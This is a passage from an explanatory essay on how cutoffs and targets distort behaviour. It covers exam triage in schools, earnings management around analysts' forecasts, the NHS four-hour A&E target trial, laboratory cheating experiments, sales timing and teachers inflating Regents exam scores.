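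The same issue affects how researchers classify Reback's work. Neal and Schanzenbach cite it as support for their findings, while Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, list it among the studies that found no triage in favour of middling pupils. Both descriptions can be right, because the pupils close to passing under Texas's minimum-competency system were often low achievers.

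Lauen and Gaddis tested the role of difficulty directly. North Carolina raised its standard for maths in 2006 and for reading in 2008. The share of pupils meeting the standard fell from 89% to 64% in maths and from 88% to 59% in reading. They used records of about 500,000 pupils to estimate how much scores rose in schools that had missed their targets the year before, and whether this effect grew after the standards rose. The table shows this growth, in standard deviations, calculated from their estimates.

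| Pupil's earlier score | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the standard | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Near the standard | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Well above the standard | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Pupils near the line benefited most, as the triage explanation predicts, although their lead over weak pupils in reading was not statistically significant. Lauen and Gaddis emphasise the gaps between the groups, but weak pupils in these schools also gained in both subjects, so there is little sign that schools abandoned them. The harder standard seems to have made schools under pressure do more for most pupils, especially those near the line.

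Ho and Polikoff find some evidence in this literature that teachers diverted attention to pupils near the cutoff, but note that other studies of test scores have not reproduced the result. The Chicago evidence is strong for Chicago, which had a demanding standard and many pupils far below it. It would be a mistake to assume the same effect in a state where nearly everyone passed.

### Did the pupils learn more?

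Even where pupils near the line gained most, their higher scores might reflect better reading and maths or only better preparation for one exam. Teachers who know which kinds of question usually appear can drill pupils on those and skip the rest of the subject. To check for this, researchers compare scores on the high-stakes exam, which determines the school's rating, with scores on a low-stakes exam that tests the same skills but doesn't affect the school. Real learning should raise scores on both exams, so a gain on the high-stakes exam alone suggests preparation specific to that exam.

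Suppose pupils near the proficiency cutoff gain eight points on the state exam and three on the other exam, measured on the same scale, while their classmates gain three on both. The pupils near the cutoff have learned no more than their classmates, and their extra five points come from preparation for the state exam. This method is imperfect because pupils may not try hard on the other exam when nothing depends on the result, and two exams rarely cover exactly the same material. Low effort would matter less when comparing groups of pupils, as long as it affected all the groups similarly.

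Jennings and Sohn (2014), in *Measure for Measure*, made this comparison in a large urban school district. On the high-stakes exams, the effect of accountability depended on how hard it was to pass. According to a summary on The Society Pages, a social science website, fewer pupils passed maths than reading. In maths, the stronger pupils improved while the weaker ones fell behind. In reading, the weaker pupils improved and the stronger ones did worse. The gap in scores therefore widened in maths, where the standard was harder, and narrowed in reading.

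Neither pattern appeared on the low-stakes exams. Jennings and Sohn conclude that teachers drilled pupils near the cutoff in skills specific to the rated exam, a practice they call *instructional triage*. Shifting attention to these pupils could still serve the law's purpose if they learned more, but drilling them for one exam is much closer to gaming.

Their result is consistent with a general improvement in learning, because an improvement shared equally by all pupils would leave the gaps on the low-stakes exam unchanged. Ho and Polikoff describe evidence of such an improvement from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national exam that has no direct consequences for individual schools. One comparison of states found that No Child Left Behind raised elementary maths scores on this exam by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Effects in reading were smaller or absent.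 So the law may have improved maths teaching in general, even if some of the extra gains near the proficiency cutoff came only from exam preparation.

Pupils' adult outcomes provide another check, since drilling for an exam shouldn't do much for a person's salary at 25. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) compared year groups that faced different degrees of pressure within the same Texas high schools in the 1990s. As Ho and Polikoff report, schools at risk of the lowest rating raised their pupils' exam scores, and those pupils were later more likely to finish college and earned more. This is good evidence that some of the score gains reflected real learning.

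The effect was negative in higher-performing schools. Deming and colleagues attribute this to schools moving low-scoring pupils into categories exempt from the exam, such as special education. Brian Jacob found that Chicago's teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made some repeat a grade before they reached an important exam, and spent less time on science and social studies.

Exemptions can also mislead an analyst who compares gains by earlier score. If a school exempts the weak pupils who are likely to do worst, the average for the remaining weak pupils rises although nobody has learned more. Neal and Schanzenbach could include only pupils who took both exams, so if exemptions of this kind became more common after the reforms, the true effect on Chicago's weakest pupils was worse than they estimated. An analyst should therefore count the pupils missing from the results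 before studying the remaining scores.

### School ratings since the 2015 law

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. States still have to test pupils and report the results, but they must also use measures such as graduation rates and progress in learning English. Far fewer schools face intervention. States have to identify the lowest 5% of schools that receive federal money for poor pupils, high schools with graduation rates below 67%, and schools where particular groups of pupils do badly.

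The law also lets states measure achievement by something other than the share of proficient pupils. In *Beyond Proficiency* (2017), Polikoff recommends an index that gives a school 1.1 points for an advanced pupil, 1 for a proficient one, 0.7 and 0.3 for the next two levels down, and zero for the lowest. Getting a pupil over the proficiency line then adds 0.3 points instead of 1, and moving a pupil out of the lowest level also adds 0.3. Teachers would have a reason to help pupils at every level, although those close to any of the four lines would still offer the easiest gains. Polikoff suggests using as many as 100 levels, which would make the reward almost continuous.

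Many states, though fewer than half, have moved beyond the simple proficiency share as a measure of achievement, and nearly all now also give schools credit for pupils' growth from year to year. Even so, Ho and Polikoff conclude in their 2025 review that proficiency rates play a major role and may drive what teachers do. Most of their information on state plans dates from 2017 to 2019, and they say policies have become more varied since the pandemic, so how much a proficiency cutoff matters to a school in 2026 depends on the state.

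The newer cutoffs also differ in how easily schools can aim at them. A school near the bottom 5% cannot know exactly what result it needs, because that depends on how other schools do. The 67% graduation rate is fixed, so a school can count its likely graduates during the year and decide whether to let a few more students graduate. It therefore makes more sense to look for bunching just above 67% than in exam scores.

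## Ruling out other causes: earnings that just meet forecasts

In schools, a cutoff can change which pupils get help without leaving a spike in the scores. With company earnings, the jump at the forecast is easy to see, but accounting researchers have argued for more than twenty years about what causes it.

Publicly traded American companies report their profits every quarter, usually as earnings per share, or profit divided by the number of shares. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast this figure, and investors compare the result with the average forecast, or consensus. Few companies miss the consensus by a cent, while many meet it exactly or beat it by a cent.

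Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found a similar jump at zero profit, with unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small falls in earnings and unusually many small rises.

The rewards for reaching these lines are mostly informal. A company that falls short may see its share price drop, its executives may lose a bonus or their jobs, and a bank may refuse to lend to a company that reports any loss. Researchers call it *earnings management* when managers use their discretion to influence the reported figure, and much of it is legal. They also call the jump a "kink", although economists would call the line a notch.

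### Three lines for one result

*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) examined the quarterly results of 5,387 companies from 1974 to 1996. It tested for jumps in the number of results at three thresholds: a profit of one cent per share, earnings in the same quarter a year before, and the consensus forecast. The test compares the number of results at the threshold with the number expected from nearby bins, and a test statistic above 2 is hard to attribute to chance. The statistic was 4.36 for the one-cent profit, 6.61 for the previous year's earnings and 5.63 for the forecast.

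To rank the three thresholds, they checked whether the jump at each one persisted among companies that had met another threshold and among companies that had missed it. The jump at a one-cent profit persisted in every case. The jump at last year's earnings appeared only among profitable companies, and the jump at the forecast appeared only among companies that had made a profit and at least matched last year's earnings.

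The order of these three thresholds may have changed since. *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (Dechow, Richardson and Tuna, 2003) found that the jumps at zero profit and at last year's earnings had shrunk over time, while the jump at the forecast had grown.

### How managers get across

A company can meet a forecast by changing an accounting estimate. Profit includes *accruals*, entries for income and costs that the company has not yet received or paid in cash, and many of these depend on managers' judgement. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, give the example of a company that understates by $10 how much its customers will fail to pay. Its profit is $10 too high this year and $10 too low next year, when the money does not arrive.

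Managers can also change what the company does, such as by postponing maintenance or training, or cutting prices to bring sales forward. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* found evidence that companies do this to avoid reporting a loss, and some evidence that they do it to meet annual forecasts. The reported profit is then accurate, but the company may lose more later than it gained. In the model that Gerakos and colleagues use, cutting $100 from advertising could cost $110 in later sales.

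Both methods borrow from future earnings, which limits how far managers will go. In an example from Degeorge and colleagues, reaching the threshold is worth 10 units to the executive, and adding M units to this year's earnings takes eᴹ − 1 units from next year's. Borrowing two units reduces next year's earnings by 6.4 and borrowing three reduces them by 19.1, so the executive will borrow to close a gap of two units but not three.

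Executives whose profit is too far below the forecast to reach it move profit into next year, since a bad result lowers the figure they will have to beat. Those slightly above the forecast hold some profit back for the same reason. The surplus of companies just above the forecast therefore includes some that lowered their reported profit as well as some that raised it, and an analyst who treated the whole surplus as concealed failures would count too many.

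The remaining method is to get analysts to lower their forecasts. Degeorge and colleagues retell a story from *Fortune* magazine in which Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief financial officer gave analysts a very bleak picture of the company's future at a meeting, then congratulated each other on lowering the analysts' expectations.

### When the cutoff moves towards the result

Unlike the other methods, talking down a forecast does not change earnings. Suppose a company will earn 50 cents per share and the consensus forecast is 51. Its managers can find another cent by changing an estimate or delaying a repair, or they can persuade analysts to forecast 50. Either way, the company meets the forecast exactly instead of missing it by a cent. But if the managers lowered the forecast, the company's accounts are the same as they would have been without a target, and it has not moved any earnings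 from next year into this one.

The usual histogram for forecasts shows reported earnings minus the forecast, so a jump at zero could mean that companies adjusted their earnings or that they talked analysts into lowering their forecasts. A jump at zero profit is better evidence about the earnings themselves, because companies can't move that threshold.

Analysts also have their own reasons to forecast low. They want access to managers, who can give them useful information, and managers like small positive surprises. An analyst who expects earnings of 50 cents a share may publish 49 without being asked. The company then beats a target that an outsider set too low, so it would be wrong to call this gaming by the company.

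Analysts can also adjust their forecasts for manipulation they expect. Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that analysts expect companies to manipulate earnings to avoid small losses but cannot tell which companies will do it. An analyst may therefore forecast a profit of one cent for a company that would have lost one cent without manipulation. If the company then reports a profit of one cent, it exactly meets a forecast that already included the manipulation.

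### Could scaling or missing companies create the jump?

Because a profit of $1 million is large for a small company but trivial for a very large one, researchers often divide earnings by the company's market value, or earnings per share by the share price, before they draw a histogram. In papers published in 2005 and 2009, the accounting scholars Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that this division, together with the choice of companies, could explain the jump at zero profit. The jump disappeared when they plotted earnings per share without dividing by price.

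Their argument depends on the fact that investors value profitable and unprofitable companies differently. Suppose, as an exaggerated example, that earnings per share range from a loss of ten cents to a profit of ten cents, with 100 companies at each cent. Shares in the profitable companies cost $10 and shares in the others cost $2. A profit of one cent is then 0.1% of the price, and a loss of one cent is 0.5%. A bin that covers half a percentage point would hold about 500 small profits but only about 100 losses, even though the original distribution, in cents per share, had no jump.

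Rounding adds another problem, which Degeorge and colleagues had already noticed. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so many report exactly zero. Dividing by share price leaves all these cases at zero but spreads out the cases near it, because one cent is a different percentage of each company's share price. Degeorge and colleagues thought that the very deep dip just below zero in Burgstahler and Dichev's graph of earnings changes was probably an artefact of this kind. They avoided the problem by using cents and leaving out the companies with the highest and lowest share prices.

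Missing companies can have a similar effect. Stock exchanges prefer to list profitable companies, so a database of listed companies may lack many small losses. Dechow and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this selection explains part of the jump and that dividing earnings by market value makes the jump larger.

Taxes can contribute too. Suppose 100 companies fall in each one-cent range of pre-tax profit or loss per share, and profits are taxed at 25% while losses get no refund. The tax squeezes profits closer together, leaving about 133 companies in each one-cent range just above zero and 100 in each range just below, without any action by managers.

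In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that a different method could make the jump disappear, and that the new method might simply be worse at detecting it. Durtschi and Easton had used $100,000 bins for companies of every size. Burgstahler and Chuk divided about 150,000 yearly results from 1990 to 2009 into four equal groups by market value and chose bins to suit each group.

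| Group | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of it | Bin chosen for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest companies | $7.5 million | 1.33% | $20,000 |
| Second group | $50.1 million | 0.20% | $100,000 |
| Third group | $235.2 million | 0.04% | $500,000 |
| Largest companies | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | $2,500,000 |

A bin that is too wide makes the jump look smaller. Suppose 100 small companies fall in each $100,000 of profit or loss, and each can raise its earnings by up to $20,000. Twenty companies cross from loss to profit. In bins of $100,000, the counts on the two sides of zero are 80 and 120. In bins of $20,000, they are 0 and 40 instead of the normal 20 each. For the largest companies, the fixed bins were much too narrow, so the shortage and surplus were spread over many bins and neighbouring bins didn't differ much.

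Only the second group had a clear jump with bins of $100,000, but all four had a statistically significant jump with the adjusted bins. Burgstahler and Chuk treat the result for the smallest companies as inconclusive because the distribution for those companies naturally peaks near zero. The combined histogram had looked smooth because the smallest companies supplied most of the cases near zero.

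Researchers who choose bin widths after seeing the data could get almost any answer, but Burgstahler and Chuk had two reasons for theirs. Earlier researchers had used bins of 0.25% to 0.5% of market value. Auditors also commonly tolerate errors of about 5% of expected earnings, which is roughly the same range for a company worth 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings.

The reply is convincing on the narrow point that the jump does not depend on dividing by price, because these histograms were in plain dollars. Burgstahler and Chuk also found jumps in earnings per share at multiples of ten cents, especially clearly at $1.00. Investors have no reason to value companies very differently on the two sides of 60 cents, so the scaling argument does not explain those jumps, but managers' preference for reporting round numbers would.

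### How much of the forecast jump comes from analysts?

Durtschi and Easton had a separate objection to the evidence from forecasts. Analysts who are too optimistic tend to be wrong by more than analysts who are too pessimistic. If 1,000 companies beat their forecasts by amounts spread evenly from one to ten cents, and 1,000 missed by amounts spread evenly from one to forty, then 100 would beat by one cent and only 25 would miss by one cent. The data of Degeorge and colleagues fit this pattern. The median company exactly met its forecast, but the average result was 5.43 cents below because some companies missed by a lot.

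Later research offered a reason why pessimistic errors are small. An analyst who wants to please managers by forecasting slightly too low can do so reliably only when earnings are easy to predict. Suppose earnings are equally likely to be any whole number of cents from 18 to 22. Lowering the forecast from 20 to 19 cents raises the company's chance of meeting the forecast from 60% to 80%. If the range were 0 to 40 cents, the same change would raise the chance only from 51% to 54%.

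In 118,730 quarterly results from 1993 to 2013, analysts had disagreed about 50% more before misses of one or two cents than before beats of the same size. The estimated chance of meeting the forecast or beating it by one cent was 14% at the upper quartile of disagreement and 35% at the lower quartile. Small beats had also seemed rarer at companies where managers had less room to manipulate earnings, but most of the links between small beats and room to manipulate disappeared after the researchers accounted for analyst disagreement. This casts doubt on the many studies that treat a small beat as a sign of manipulation.

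*Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?* (Barth, Landsman and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the jump comes from analysts. An analyst's report usually contains an earnings forecast, a target price for the shares and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. Barth and colleagues found that analysts with good news often raise the target price or the recommendation but do not raise the earnings forecast enough, a practice the researchers call *bundling*. The forecast is then too low, and an outsider can predict the error from the rest of the report.

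They estimated the size of this bias for each industry and year, using data other than the forecasts they were correcting, and then removed it. In the version of the paper from March 2026, there are 2.43 small beats for every small miss before the correction and 1.49 after it. If beats and misses would otherwise be equally common, the ratio would be 1, so the share due to analysts is

(2.43 − 1.49)/(2.43 − 1) = 0.94/1.43, or about 66%.

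The 66% reduction depends on how the excess of small beats is measured. A ratio of 2.43 means that 71% of small surprises are beats, and a ratio of 1.49 means that 60% are. The excess over one half therefore falls from about 21 percentage points to 10, a reduction of 53%. The calculation also assumes that honest earnings and unbiased forecasts would produce equal numbers of small beats and small misses, and nobody can observe whether they would.

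The 66% is not entirely due to analysts, nor is the remainder entirely due to managers. An analyst may set a low forecast because a manager encouraged it. Barth and colleagues also found less use of discretionary accruals to reach the forecast at companies whose analysts bundle more. If analysts stopped aiming low, managers might therefore manipulate earnings more, and the jump might shrink by less than the correction suggests.

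### Evidence that points back to managers

Managers are more likely to sell shares in their own company after it has just met a forecast than after it has just missed one. This could be because good news lifts the share price, but the pattern does not hold for other insiders, such as large shareholders, who know the company well but cannot influence its reported earnings. It is also weaker at companies with independent boards. These comparisons suggest that managers who plan to sell first make sure the company meets the forecast, although they could do this by influencing either the forecast or the reported earnings.

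Next year's earnings help distinguish these two methods, because borrowing profit from next year reduces those earnings and lowering a forecast does not. Gerakos and colleagues used data from 1984 to 2022 to compare companies that met their fourth-quarter forecast or beat it by a cent with companies that missed by one or two cents. Profits lasted less well at the companies that met or beat the forecast. For each extra dollar of current profit, their change in profit in the next period was about 9 cents worse than at the companies that missed. The difference came from accruals, with no significant difference in cash flows, as would be expected if companies had used optimistic accounting estimates.

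Degeorge and colleagues had tried a similar test using last year's earnings as the threshold. Companies that fell short by up to five cents improved by an average of 9.5 cents the following year, while those that matched last year's earnings or beat them by up to four cents improved by 7.1. However, growth was also weak among companies that had much less reason to borrow from future earnings. Those that had beaten the threshold by five to nine cents improved by only 6.5 cents.

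A more direct test uses forecasts that change for reasons unrelated to the company. When two brokerages that both cover the same company merge, one of their analysts often loses their job. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, identified 27 such mergers and estimated from past forecasts how optimistic each analyst tended to be. If an optimist leaves, the consensus falls even though nothing has happened at the company.

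Shore found that when the forecast shifted by one standard deviation, reported earnings moved by 1.04 standard deviations in the same direction, entirely through accruals. This is strong evidence that managers adjust earnings to forecasts, and it avoids the problem of managers influencing the forecast. But the response was just as large when the forecast fell as when it rose. A simple reward for meeting the forecast would not obviously produce that symmetry, so the jump in the number of firms that just meet forecasts may show only part of a broader habit of reporting what analysts expect.

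Evidence from accruals is much less clear at zero profit. Dechow and colleagues estimated *discretionary accruals*, the part of accruals that sales, equipment and similar factors do not explain. Companies with small profits had unusually high discretionary accruals, as we would expect if they manipulated earnings, but so did companies with small losses. The jump in the number of companies just above zero profit was no smaller among those whose discretionary accruals reduced their profits. Either the estimates fail to detect the manipulation or accounting tricks are not the main cause of the jump.

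Burgstahler and Dichev found that cash flows also rise at the threshold. Dechow and colleagues point out that a clear goal, such as making a profit this year, can motivate employees to work harder. If so, the threshold caused the jump, but through useful distortion rather than gaming.

Some researchers doubt that manipulation is common. Gerakos and colleagues report that Ray Ball, an accounting professor, finds it implausible that academics can detect widespread manipulation from public figures when auditors with much better information apparently cannot. On the other side, Burgstahler and Chuk cite a survey in which 99.4% of chief financial officers believed that at least some companies manage their earnings, although we can infer very little from this about how many companies do.

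### The jump at zero profit has faded

In 2002, after several accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee auditors and required companies to report on their internal financial controls. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the jump at zero profit vanished soon afterwards and had not come back. Researchers had previously confirmed the jump in several countries, according to *Disappearance of the zero earnings discontinuity* (2022).

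Scaling and selection do not easily explain why the bunching disappeared, because researchers were still dividing by market value and using databases of listed companies after 2002. Burgstahler and Chuk note that these artefacts would have had to change at the same time as the law, and Gilliam and colleagues found no such change.

The Act may not fully explain why the jump at zero disappeared, however, because Dechow and colleagues had already seen it shrinking in data from before the Act passed. A smooth histogram at zero also doesn't show that managers stopped adjusting earnings. They may have cared less about zero and more about forecasts, where the jump was growing, and Gerakos and colleagues found reversals in data that run to 2022.

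In a later review, *What Have We Learned About Earnings Management?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2017) conclude that managers' efforts to reach benchmarks are the simplest and most complete explanation for the jumps as a whole. This seems right for the jump at zero profit before 2002, as long as "efforts" includes real work as well as accounting. The explanation is weaker for forecasts. Managers respond to them, but a large part of the surplus of firms that just meet forecasts comes from where analysts set them.

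### Questions to ask about any spike

The dispute over earnings suggests several checks that apply equally to hospitals, schools and other institutions:

- Who sets the cutoff? A legislature that fixes a number for everyone has less reason to favour one institution than an analyst who depends on a company's managers for information.
- Who can move it, and when? If the cutoff is negotiable, compare its early and final values, and plot the raw results as well as their distance from the cutoff.
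- How is the variable scaled? Redraw the histogram in the original units, with bins that suit institutions of different sizes. If the spike disappears, find out whether the new version could have detected one.
- Which cases are absent? Count the companies without a share price, the pupils exempt from the exam or the patients whose visits nobody recorded, and check whether more are missing on one side of the line.
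- Do independent signs of manipulation rise at the line? Useful signs include profits that reverse, insiders who sell, and records that disagree with a second source. They should be more common just past the cutoff than on either side of it. Since institutions near a cutoff may also differ in size, growth or predictability, the comparison has to allow for several differences at once. Byzalov and Basu (2019), in *Modeling the Determinants of Meet-or-Just-Beat Behavior in Distribution Discontinuity Tests*, developed a test that does this, and it changed the interpretation of a major finding about earnings.

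## Testing the cause by changing the target or who records it

A histogram shows what happened with the cutoff in place. The counterfactual distribution is estimated from the results of the same staff working under the same reward, so it can't show whether they would have worked as hard with no deadline or found something else to game. Someone has to change the reward to find that out.

A government can test whether a cutoff caused a spike by replacing the threshold with an average or a fixed payment per unit. If it did, the spike should shrink, and the rest of the histogram will show what people do instead. The government can also move the cutoff, say from 240 minutes to 300. A spike caused by the target should move with it, while one caused by clerks rounding to the nearest hour would stay at 240. A third test is to leave the cutoff alone and have an outsider record the results. If the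 spike then disappears, the previous record-keepers were probably creating it when they recorded the results. If it remains, they were more likely changing the cases themselves, for example by moving patients sooner.

In June 2010, the English government lowered the share of emergency patients that hospitals had to deal with within four hours from 98% to 95%, but kept the four-hour limit. The national share had been averaging 98%, and it fell to 95% almost immediately. The change applied to every hospital at once, so there was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of a change in illness or staffing that would have produced a drop of that size at that moment. Hospitals had apparently been doing little more than was needed to meet the target.

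### Fourteen trusts measured on their average

In a larger test that began in May 2019, 14 hospital trusts replaced the four-hour target with a measure of the average time patients spent in the department. The prime minister had asked Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, to review the main waiting-time targets. In *Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards*, Powis (2019) argued that an average would encourage hospitals to shorten very long stays and would let doctors take a little longer if that avoided an admission.

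In a department with 100 patients, if one leaves after five hours instead of eleven, the average stay falls by 3.6 minutes, but the share who leave within four hours doesn't change. If a doctor keeps another patient 30 minutes longer so that the patient can go home instead of to a ward, the average rises by only 0.3 minutes, but the extra half-hour could make that patient miss the four-hour target.

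NHS England chose sites that were varied and broadly typical in region, size and performance. According to its report *Impact of CRS Field Testing on A&E Timeseries* (2023), it agreed with the trusts to monitor the new measures instead of the four-hour target, so that the old target would not affect the results. The target did not disappear completely, because patients at these hospitals kept their rights under the NHS Constitution, which includes the four-hour pledge.

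The first results were encouraging. NHS England's *Measuring what matters*, a November 2019 update, reported that the number of patients spending over 12 hours in A&E had fallen faster at the trial sites than in a control group. By January, 12-hour waits were rising, but Powis's *Clinical Review of Standards* (2020) reported that they were rising more slowly at the trial sites than elsewhere. The share of patients admitted to hospital was also falling faster at the trial sites. Neither document gives the figures behind these comparisons.

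Others were more cautious. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2019) objected that the test was short and took place in summer, and that a different mix of patients could change the share admitted. The Nuffield Trust said that many patients had waited longer and that it was unclear who had gained or lost. The King's Fund had already pointed out that NHS England planned to test the A&E measures for six months, compared with 18 months for its new ambulance standards.

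One of the college's worries was a small increase in the average time for patients who went home. A change in which patients go home can raise this average even if most waits stay the same. Suppose 80 patients go home after an average of 150 minutes. Two more, whom doctors would have admitted at minute 235 under the old target, now go home at minute 265. The average rises to about 153 minutes, although 80 of the 82 patients waited no longer than before and the other two avoided a hospital stay. The same increase could also mean that everyone waited three minutes longer for no benefit. A researcher would need the full distribution of stays to tell these apart.

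NHS England's *Transformation of urgent and emergency care* (2020) recommended replacing the four-hour target with ten measures, including the average time in A&E, reported separately for patients who were admitted and those who went home, and the number of patients who spent more than 12 hours there. It proposed dropping the four-hour measure because managers might otherwise keep concentrating on it. NHS England's *Clinically led review of urgent and emergency care standards* (2021) reported that 67% of respondents to the public consultation supported the replacement.

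Ministers rejected the ten proposed measures in 2022. HSJ reported that they and senior NHS figures thought the measures too confusing for patients and a government trying to hold the service to account. A study linking long A&E waits to higher mortality had also alarmed them. The trial sites went back to reporting four-hour results in June 2023, and the National Audit Office still listed the 95% target in September 2026.

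### Did the spike shrink at the trial sites?

The spike in admissions just before four hours may have shrunk at the trial sites. Powis told NHS England's board in January 2020 that it had, but he did not say by how much or whether it had also shrunk elsewhere. In *The clinically led review of NHS access standards in England*, Henderson and Boyle (2021), then president and vice-president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, saw "some indication" that the spike in the last 15 minutes had lessened, along with a fall in short hospital stays. They thought the pilots had limited value beyond showing that the change did not lead to catastrophe.

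No published analysis appears to measure the spike in departures at the 14 trusts before and after the change. *Effect of removing the 4-hour access standard in the ED* (2023) used the right kind of data, patient records from one English department between April 2018 and December 2019, but its main outcomes were admission rate, length of stay and ambulance handover time.

The missing calculation would be fairly simple. Suppose the excess mass before four hours fell from 140 patients to 60 at the trial sites, and from 140 to 120 at similar hospitals that kept the target. The spike at the trial sites would have shrunk by 20 patients anyway, so the trial would account for 60 of the 80-patient fall. NHS England has the records of individual visits needed for this calculation.

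The monthly totals are an indirect clue. The table gives the percentage of patients who left within four hours. The last figure for other trusts is an estimate based on NHS England's statement that including the trial sites lowered the national result by 0.7 percentage points.

| | Trial sites | Other trusts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| April 2019, just before the trial | 83.6 | 85.3 |
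| June 2023, just after the trial | 67.8 | about 74 |

In the 18 months before the trial, the 14 trusts were never more than two points behind the others. Four years later they were about six points behind. The share within four hours could have fallen because staff stopped hurrying patients out at minute 235 or because these hospitals became slower, and there is evidence of the second. HSJ compared the summers of 2019 and 2022 and found that the typical trust's average wait for admitted patients had risen by around 2 hours 40 minutes at the trial sites and by just over two hours elsewhere. The trial had already begun by summer 2019, so this comparison misses any immediate effect, and the pandemic came between the two summers.

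This result is disappointing because the average was supposed to reduce very long waits. One likely reason is that the trial weakened the incentive as well as changing its form. Henderson and Boyle say that trust boards at the trial sites were excused from operational reporting, and that removing this oversight clearly let crowding get worse. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine also blames a lack of transparent reporting in its *RCEM Response to the Clinical Review of Standards consultation* (2021). The Nuffield Trust had warned that waits would probably rise if hospitals had no target level for the average.

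The trial therefore compared a threshold that had consequences with an average that had few. A smaller spike could mean that averages encourage less distortion near four hours, or only that managers were under less pressure. Nobody tested an average backed by fines, published rankings or phone calls to the chief executive.

The reverse problem arose at hospitals outside the trial, where the rush to beat the deadline seems to have outlasted much of the pressure to meet it. HSJ's *‘Four-hour rush’ continuing at top A&Es* (2022) found that many trusts, including several of the best performers on the target, were still treating large numbers of patients in the last ten minutes before the deadline, although NHS England had substantially wound down its enforcement. Staff may have carried on because the computer alerts and routines were still in place, or because they believed in the target. Either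 way, the reward may have caused the spike even if the spike persists for a while after the reward weakens.

### Cheating for a target in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid several of these problems because the researchers decide who works under which reward and can find out what each person really did.

Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon compared three pay schemes in an experiment for *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, published in 2010. Participants made words from jumbled letters and reported their own scores. Some earned a bonus for reaching a target, some earned a fixed amount for each word, and others competed in a tournament for a bonus. People made about the same number of real words under each scheme, with no statistically significant differences. But those with a target cheated significantly more than those under either other scheme. They claimed more false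 words and made false claims in more rounds, and more of them cheated at least once.

A dislike of lying may work here like the fixed cost of falsifying a record. Suppose people would give up 50 cents to avoid lying. Somebody with eight words would then be tempted to add one if reaching a target of nine paid $2. If each word paid 20 cents, only people willing to invent at least three would be tempted.

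A tournament also has a cutoff, with a bonus on one side and nothing on the other, but competitors don't know in advance how many words they need to win. That uncertainty may have made one more false word less attractive, just as random error in the result weakens the incentive to aim at a fixed cutoff.

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, published in 2004 by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, reports an earlier experiment that examined people who had narrowly failed more closely. It also used a word game that participants scored themselves. Some had a goal of nine words per round and would be paid for reaching it. Others had the same goal without the payment, and a third group just had to do their best. The researchers could later compare each person's claims with the words they had written.

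People who had missed their goal were more likely to overstate their scores than people who were trying to do their best, especially if they had fallen just short. A spike at a target suggests this pattern, but here the researchers observed it in each person, so they did not need to estimate a counterfactual distribution.

The unpaid goal also led to false claims. A company that replaces its bonus with a commission may therefore still get false reports around the old target if managers keep announcing it and praising people who reach it. The same could happen in a hospital where everyone still watches the four-hour mark.

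Both experiments involved small sums and a word game, so the amount of cheating is a poor guide to how much to expect from a doctor or a sales team. The comparison between schemes is more useful. People in Cadsby, Song and Tapon's experiment did the same task with the same opportunity to lie, so the form of the reward is the most likely reason that cheating differed.

### Sales that arrive before the deadline

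Salespeople can reach a target without lying by changing when a customer buys. Paul Oyer tested for this in his 1998 paper *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*. Sales quotas and executive bonuses often depend on results for the company's financial year, and American companies end that year in different months. If quotas affect sales, a manufacturer whose year ends in June should have a surge in June that a competitor with a December year-end does not.

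Oyer found that manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year and less at the beginning than their usual seasonal patterns would predict. This comparison works much like moving the cutoff, because companies with similar customers have deadlines in different months. Holiday shopping, for example, would affect competitors in the same month regardless of when their financial years end.

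The low sales at the start of the next year suggest that some year-end orders would have arrived anyway. Company totals cannot separate these from extra orders that salespeople won by working harder or cutting prices. A researcher needs data on individual deals to see what the deadline cost the company.

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin studied a large seller of business software that raised a salesperson's commission rate as her sales for the quarter accumulated. Salespeople timed their deals to take advantage of the higher rates, and they accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal was worth more to them. Larkin estimated that the mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. He also checked whether the company was deliberately charging customers different prices, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

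Suppose the commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson expects to close one $1 million deal this quarter and another next quarter, earning $50,000 on each. If she gets the second customer to sign now by offering a 20% discount, she still earns $50,000 on the first deal but earns $120,000 on the second. The company loses $200,000 in revenue and pays her $70,000 more in commission.

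The cutoff in this example is a kink, but the rate of pay rises there, so salespeople have no reason to stop just past it. They want to finish either well below the cutoff or far beyond it, which would leave few quarterly totals near $1 million instead of a spike. An analyst who looked only for bunching would miss an expensive distortion, which Larkin could detect because he had the dates and prices of the deals.

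### New York changes who marks the exams

The Regents exams, which New York high school students take to graduate, provide the clearest test of who creates a spike. For many years, teachers marked their own school's papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff found too few scores just below the important pass marks and too many at or just above them. In a 2016 draft, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks.

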